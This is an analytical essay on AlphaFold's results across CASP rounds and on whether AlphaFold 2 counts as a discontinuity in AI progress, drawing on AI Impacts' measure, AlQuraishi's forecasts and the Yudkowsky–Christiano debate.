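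Some scientists objected that a true solution should not rely on the sequences of related proteins, since a real protein folds without them. Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that this reliance had fallen sharply. On the hardest targets of CASP12 and CASP13, accuracy declined when alignments contained fewer related sequences, but in CASP14 it did not. They acknowledged that DeepMind's own tests on a much larger set of proteins still showed some dependence below about 30 sequences. Even in that range, some models built from a single sequence were very accurate.

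One case from CASP14 shows how much AlphaFold's accuracy could still depend on related sequences. The organisers released an RNA polymerase of 2,180 residues both whole and as nine separate domains. For four of the domains, a search with the domain's own sequence found far fewer related sequences than a search with the whole protein. Jumper and colleagues modelled these domains with both sets of related sequences. The larger set raised the score for T1033 from 44 to 89 and for T1043 from 17 to 76, but hardly changed the score for a third domain.

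One clear failure in CASP15 was T1131, the lowest-scoring target, which belongs to a rapidly evolving family of aphid proteins with no detectable relatives outside the family. The family's sequences were available only on a specialised website. The language models entered in CASP15 performed poorly, although some researchers had hoped that such models, which learn from large collections of individual sequences, would remove the need for an alignment. The reply to the objection therefore holds for many proteins but not all.

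Another objection was that AlphaFold 2 doesn't explain how a protein folds. This objection rests partly on a 1968 argument that a chain has far too many possible shapes to find the right one by chance, so its sequence must specify a folding pathway. Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider that argument fallacious because the free energy falls progressively as a protein folds, which guides the chain towards its final shape, and because local constraints rule out most shapes. They also point out that many artificial proteins fold correctly even though their designers never specified a pathway.

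The other part of the objection is that nobody knows what the network has learned. Kryshtafovych and colleagues argue that it must generalise, because possible atomic arrangements vastly outnumber those in the Protein Data Bank. But they do not think it has learned the physical forces in the usual sense. On three targets, AlphaFold 2 accurately modelled the parts that bind zinc or haem, even though the calculation included neither. A physical simulation would normally need the zinc or haem to hold those parts in place. These replies make a good case that a program can predict the finished structure without simulating folding, but they do not explain how proteins fold.

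### Single proteins after 2020

DeepMind did not enter CASP15 in 2022, but all the most successful methods used AlphaFold 2. Simpkin, Mesdaghi and colleagues report that no single group stood out in *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023). They also assessed all single chains together for the first time, because dividing them by whether a template was available had lost much of its importance.

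The trend line was very similar to CASP14's, and other measures showed a slight gain. The best models had a root-mean-square error below 3 angstroms on over 90 percent of targets and below 1 angstrom on 40 percent. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute the small gain to the limits of experiment. Once a model is as accurate as the structure used to judge it, the test can't measure further improvement.

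AlphaFold 2 with its standard settings scored substantially below the best-model line, especially on targets with little similarity to known proteins. The leading groups generated many more candidate structures and often adjusted the alignments, which raised the score by 10 percent or more on about a third of the targets. An ordinary user in 2022 would therefore have got worse results from the software than that line suggests.

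CASP16 (2024) showed almost no further gain, even though many groups now had AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's next version. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2026) again attribute this to experimental uncertainty and report fewer poor models than before. Experimental uncertainty explains the lack of gain better for the highest-scoring units than for the rest. The best model scored below 90 on 21 of the 54 units assessed, and 18 of those came from proteins of at least 500 residues. Large proteins may have less certain experimental structures, but the methods could also still have room to improve on them.

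### Complexes and RNA

The next large jump came in protein complexes. CASP measures accuracy where two chains meet with the Interface Contact Score, which combines contact precision (P) with recall (R, the share of real contacts that the model contains):

ICS = 2PR / (P + R)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a model can't score well by predicting only a few safe contacts. According to CASP, accuracy by this measure almost doubled from CASP14 to CASP15. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the share of targets with high-quality models rose from under 10 percent to over 60 percent, and they credit deep learning. Most of the best groups used a version of AlphaFold that DeepMind had trained on complexes.

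Progress then slowed. The average score in CASP16 was around 0.8, somewhat higher than in CASP15, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues caution that the targets may have been slightly easier. They think the experimental limit is probably higher than 0.8, so the ceiling argument for single proteins does not apply to complexes. The assessors' paper, *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, describes the problem as unsolved. More than 30 percent of the targets were very difficult, and each group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Antibodies bound to their antigens were particularly hard to predict, probably because the two have not evolved together, so their sequences give little information about where they touch.

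Deep learning has brought no such jump for RNA, a molecule that can also fold into complex shapes. CASP added RNA in 2022, with 12 targets. Traditional methods did better than deep learning that year. In 2024, with 42 targets, the best deep learning methods were still no better than traditional ones, and almost all models were poor when no related structure was available. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably a lack of training data, because the Protein Data Bank contains far fewer structures of RNA than of proteins.

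### CASP17

CASP (2026) noted that the 2024 results suggested a plateau, and it focused the 2026 round on areas where deep learning had done badly. The organisers looked for immune complexes, RNA and DNA without known relatives, membrane proteins, proteins with few related sequences, and structures of more than 1,000 amino acids. They planned to release the results the day before the conference opened on 30 November.

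Early press coverage reported placings without accuracy scores. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an article for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins. A placing compares a group only with its rivals in the same year, so it can't extend the accuracy curve. Even the average scores will need careful interpretation, because the organisers deliberately chose harder proteins. The old difficulty scale may only partly correct for this, since it doesn't include protein size or the number of related sequences.

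## Whether the record shows discontinuous progress

People who forecast artificial intelligence disagree about whether new abilities arrive steadily or in sudden jumps. The answer affects what governments and researchers should prepare for. If growth is steady, weaker systems give some warning of stronger ones, and several groups will probably reach a new ability at about the same time. A sudden jump could leave one group far ahead before anyone else has adjusted. AlphaFold is a useful test case because CASP has a long record of blind results to compare it with.

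Two AI researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, debated the question in writing in 2021. Yudkowsky, who expects abrupt change, cited AlphaFold 2 as a historical example. He thought that its parts probably had precedents around the AI field but that only DeepMind knew how to combine them, and that the result shocked specialists who had already been shocked by the first AlphaFold. Christiano, who expects AI to become more useful gradually, took no position on how accurate AlphaFold 2 was. He said he had no idea what it was good for or how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that its value was fairly small. He would be surprised by a technology worth far more than the money spent developing it. CASP measures accuracy, not economic value, so its record is relevant to Yudkowsky's example but can't settle the disagreement.

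### Measuring a jump in years

In the *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, searched 38 trends in the history of technology for sudden jumps. The group defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would have predicted, and expresses its size in years. AI Impacts (2019) describes the calculation, which also subtracts the time that actually passed:

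Discontinuity = (gain since the last data point / earlier gain per year) − years since the last data point

Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later it reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least 10 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls a jump robust if a researcher also judges the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

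Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial discontinuity and 12 had one that was both large and robust. The researchers picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so the shares are probably lower for technology in general. The two AI cases were the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Neither showed a jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate, although the researchers had only two earlier years of results to compare AlexNet with. The published case studies do not include protein structure prediction.

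The size of a discontinuity depends on the earlier rate of progress. At an illustrative plateau rate of 0.5 GDT_TS points a year, a 20-point gain in one two-year round equals 40 years of progress, so the discontinuity is 38 years. From 2016 to 2018, CASP's average for the best free-modelling models rose by 6.4 points a year. At that rate, the same gain equals about 3 years of progress, so the discontinuity is about 1 year.

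### AlQuraishi's two verdicts

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered CASP13 with his own method, described the first AlphaFold's advance in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) as roughly "two CASPs in one", or more precisely about 1.8. He compared it with the average gain per round from CASP10 to CASP12 in the top group's mean free-modelling score. The second-placed group, led by Yang Zhang, improved by almost exactly that average. An advance of 1.8 rounds is 3.6 years of progress in 2 years, which in AI Impacts' terms is a discontinuity of 1.6 years.

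AlQuraishi warned readers to treat the estimate with great caution because it depended on so few rounds. His unit is the average of a small gain in CASP11 and a large one in CASP12, which he noted was about as large as AlphaFold's in absolute terms. AlphaFold's gain in 2018 was therefore ordinary compared with CASP12 alone, but huge compared with the ten years before CASP10, when by his account progress was basically flat.

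He also forecast that two more rounds might bring the average to about 85 if the trend including AlphaFold continued. He considered that score a solution for a protein's overall shape, though not for its details. He saw no real reason to assume that the trend would continue without new ideas. He pointed out that DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event, so its engineering might not give the same boost again.

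AlQuraishi judged the next round very differently in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). He described the 2018 result as faster than normal but within the usual bounds of academic progress, and wrote that he had never expected to see a scientific advance as rapid as the one in 2020. When he first heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed a median score of around 80, but it was 92.4. Some readers credited him with predicting this. He replied that he "most certainly had not", since in 2018 he had expected most targets to pass 90 only in the late 2020s.

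By that expectation, AlphaFold 2 arrived about eight years early. AlQuraishi had also expected a median backbone error of 4 angstroms by 2022, and AlphaFold 2 achieved 1.6 in 2020. The next best group was roughly where he had forecast the field would be, so he seems to have been wrong mainly about DeepMind. He compared the advance to having the image-recognition accuracy of 2020 in 2012, also a gap of eight years. An expert's surprise differs from a departure from a fitted trend, but it gives a rough check on the calculation. The eight-year gap is just under AI Impacts' ten-year mark.

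### The calculation on one series

Our World in Data (2022) publishes the best team's median score on free-modelling targets for each round from 2006 to 2020. The values are approximate because Our World in Data read them off a chart with a digitising tool. That chart came from the AI Index (2021), Stanford University's yearly report on AI, which had adapted it from a DeepMind blog post, so the choice to present progress this way was originally DeepMind's.

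These values can't be combined with the papers' trend lines or CASP's averages, which use the best model from any group. In 2016 that average was 52.9, while the best single team had a median of about 40. Using one figure as the start of a trend and the other as the end would count the difference in method as a change in accuracy.

For the last three rounds, AIhub's *alphafold advances protein folding research* (2020) gives around 40 in 2016, under 60 in 2018 and 87.0 in 2020. If the middle value was 58, the score rose by 18 points and then by 29. The size of the 2020 discontinuity depends on the baseline as follows:

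| Baseline | Points a year | Years of progress in 29 points | Discontinuity in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative plateau | 0.5 | 58 | 56 years |
| 2006 to 2018, if the score was flat until 2016 | 1.5 | 19 | 17 years |
| 2016 to 2018 | 9 | 3 | 1 year |

The step counts as a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' ten-year mark if the earlier rate was below about 2.4 points a year, and as a large one by the hundred-year mark only if the rate was below 0.3. Nielsen (2023) reports in *How is AI impacting science?* that winners typically scored between 30 and 50 through the 2010s, so a long baseline gives a rate low enough for a substantial discontinuity. A large one would require an almost perfectly flat trend, and if the earlier rate were zero, any gain at all would count as infinitely large.

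AI Impacts lets its researchers judge whether several years of surprisingly fast progress mark the start of a new, faster trend. If so, they can measure later points against that trend. A forecaster in late 2018 had good grounds for deciding that one had begun, since contact prediction had already improved sharply by 2016. But the 2018 point in this series is DeepMind's, so a baseline of 2016 to 2018 treats the first AlphaFold as part of the normal progress against which the second is measured.

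One way around this is to treat both AlphaFolds as a single event and compare them with the rest of the field. AlQuraishi's estimate implies that the runner-up gained a little over half as much as AlphaFold in 2018, which would be about 10 points in this series, or 5 a year. At that rate, the 47-point gain from 2016 to 2020 equals a little over nine years of progress. It took four years, so the discontinuity is about five years. This figure is very rough, because AlQuraishi used means and this series consists of medians. It is still probably the fairest of these comparisons, because its baseline includes the rest of the field's acceleration but not DeepMind's.

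### What a bounded score can register

The case for calling AlphaFold 2 a discontinuity is that earlier progress was slow, the improvement was very large, one group was far ahead of the rest, and its models matched experiments in accuracy. AlQuraishi reports that the organisers found the CASP14 targets harder than those of the previous few rounds, so easy proteins don't explain the size of the improvement.

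But the ceiling on GDT_TS limits how large a jump can appear. In 2018 the best team's median was 58. Even a perfect 100 in 2020 would have been a gain of 42 points, or less than five years of progress at the rate of the previous two years. No result in CASP14 could have reached the ten-year mark with that two-year baseline, so falling short of it is not evidence against a discontinuity.

Measuring the remaining error avoids some of this. AI Impacts did so for AlexNet, using the error rate, its logarithm and its inverse. In the best team's series, the distance from 100 fell by 30 percent, from 60 to 42, and then by 69 percent, to 13. On a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage cuts count as equal progress, the second step was 3.3 times the first. This is 6.6 years of progress at the earlier rate in two years, a discontinuity of 4.6 years instead of 1.

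If the true ceiling is 90, the distances are 50, 32 and 3, and the same calculation gives 8.6 years. That figure deserves little weight because it depends heavily on the last 3 points, which are within the uncertainty of the experiments. Still, it shows that with the fast recent baseline, the same three scores can give anything from 1 to almost 9 years.

Predictions can suddenly become more useful when they reach experimental accuracy, even if their accuracy has risen gradually. Yudkowsky made this point about AlphaFold, saying that the first version foreshadowed the second, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of determining structures. A crystallographer who needs a model above a certain accuracy gets nothing from one just below it. Such thresholds are a good reason to expect abrupt effects from AI in some fields, but a weaker reason to think that the underlying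 ability jumped, since a steady rise would also cross them.

### Two years between readings

The CASP scores would be the same whether the 29-point gain between CASP13 and CASP14 came steadily, at 14.5 points a year, or within a few weeks, when one change to the network began to work. AI Impacts' calculation does not distinguish the two either, because it uses only the total gain and the time between measurements. The difference between two years and a few weeks matters a lot to someone planning how to respond to a new AI ability.

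Work published between rounds gives a little evidence of progress before 2018. In *Distance-based Protein Folding Powered by Deep Learning*, Jinbo Xu (2018) tested a method that predicts distances between residues on 37 hard targets from CASP12. The method found the correct fold for 21 of them, counting the best of five models for each target. Xu's own contact-based method found 9, and the best human group in CASP12 had found 11. The structures were already public when Xu ran the test, so the result is weaker evidence than a blind round, but it suggests that a good part of the improvement seen in CASP13 was under way outside DeepMind.

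AlQuraishi thought so too. Xu used distances, which are more informative than contacts, but had a simple folding procedure, while Zhang's group had a sophisticated folding procedure but used only contacts. AlQuraishi speculated that without AlphaFold, the field might have combined the two approaches by CASP14 in 2020. On this account, DeepMind achieved part of the expected 2020 result in 2018, which fits an advance of about two years.

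The CASP record has results for AlphaFold 2 from only one date, so it can't show how quickly the system's accuracy grew while DeepMind was building it, or whether a version from 2019 would already have beaten everyone else.

### A jump in effort

DeepMind was a well-funded company entering a field of mostly academic groups, so its arrival may mark a sudden increase in effort more than a sudden change in what was possible. Christiano had made a similar argument about Go, where he thought a jump was to be expected once a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. He did not apply the argument to AlphaFold, and said he did not know the size of the protein field. If it does apply, AlphaFold is weaker evidence about future AI, because Christiano expects that companies will by then be spending so much on important systems that a newcomer could not easily outspend them.

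AlQuraishi's analysis of the 2018 result gives the argument some support. He attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement to simple ideas, such as using the whole distribution of distances, and half to sophisticated engineering of the neural network. DeepMind tried and discarded much more complicated designs before it found the simple one, and AlQuraishi doubted that the team would have found it without the staff and computing power to test many possibilities quickly.

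But the other groups together probably put in more effort than DeepMind did. Nielsen counts over a hundred of them, and some had worked on the problem since the 1990s. If total effort determined progress, DeepMind's entry should have added only modestly to it. The blogger couteiral, in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, calls AlphaFold 2 a side project at DeepMind and observes that far more resources have gone into its successors while progress seems to have slowed. The comparison is imperfect because the successors deal with harder problems, such as how proteins bind to other molecules, and a side project at DeepMind could still be larger than any single academic team.

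Total effort may also be the wrong thing to measure. The academic groups competed with one another and worked separately and largely in secret between rounds, as AlQuraishi describes, so their advances did not accumulate. A hundred groups that each build a complete prediction program repeat much of one another's work. DeepMind's advantage was probably the amount of effort it could concentrate on one design, together with its expertise in machine learning. This weakens the claim that outsiders could have predicted the jump from spending alone. It also leaves open the possibility that a similar concentration of talent could produce a jump in a field where total spending is already high.

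### How quickly others caught up

AlphaFold 2's lead narrowed within a year, which suggests that the program did not depend on a discovery nobody else was near. The main academic response came from David Baker's group at the University of Washington, which released RoseTTAFold in the summer of 2021, well under a year after CASP14. Its accuracy approached that of AlphaFold 2 but did not equal it. Academic groups had already passed the first AlphaFold by CASP14, much as AlQuraishi had expected when he estimated how much of its success came from simple ideas.

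Later programs narrowed the gap further. *SimpleFold* (2025) lists the Baker group's RoseTTAFold2 with AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold as the best folding models on CAMEO22, a standard set of test proteins less demanding than CASP14's. Independent groups had their own versions of AlphaFold 3 by August 2026, when Scientific American (2026) reported on DeepMind's decision to break up the AlphaFold team. Moult told the magazine that the breakup would not seriously affect the work's usefulness, because others were now doing it too.

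DeepMind led its nearest rival by less than a year, far less than a discontinuity of 17 or 56 years, but its rivals knew from CASP14 that near-experimental accuracy was possible. They had also seen an outline of DeepMind's method, though AlQuraishi complained that the presentation "barely resembled a methods talk". He thought that knowing a solution existed was important in itself, since it turned much of the remaining work from science into engineering. How quickly the rivals caught up therefore shows that the method was easy to follow once someone had demonstrated it. It is much harder to say how long the field would have needed without the demonstration. The only dated estimate here is AlQuraishi's, which pointed to the late 2020s.

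### From one field to AI in general

Protein structure prediction was well suited to a sudden advance by machine learning because developers had a large public archive to train on and an agreed score to aim for. Many abilities that concern AI forecasters, such as doing original research or running a company, have no comparable archive or agreed measure. Progress across AI as a whole could also be smooth despite a jump in one well-defined task, because jumps in many tasks at different times would average out.

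AlphaFold is also a case people discuss because it looked like a jump, and examples selected this way are little help in estimating how often jumps happen. AI Impacts gives the same caution about its own collection. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats jumps of more than about ten years as rare on measures that people care about. It considers arguments that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities) would be an exception and finds them uncompelling, but not decisively so. Adding AlphaFold 2 to the list of jumps would change that base rate only slightly.

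Forecasters can learn more from the case about how far to trust a trend. AlQuraishi knew the field well, based his forecast on the fast recent rate of progress and allowed for DeepMind's arrival, yet his predicted date was still too late by most of a decade. A forecast based on the long plateau would have been further off.
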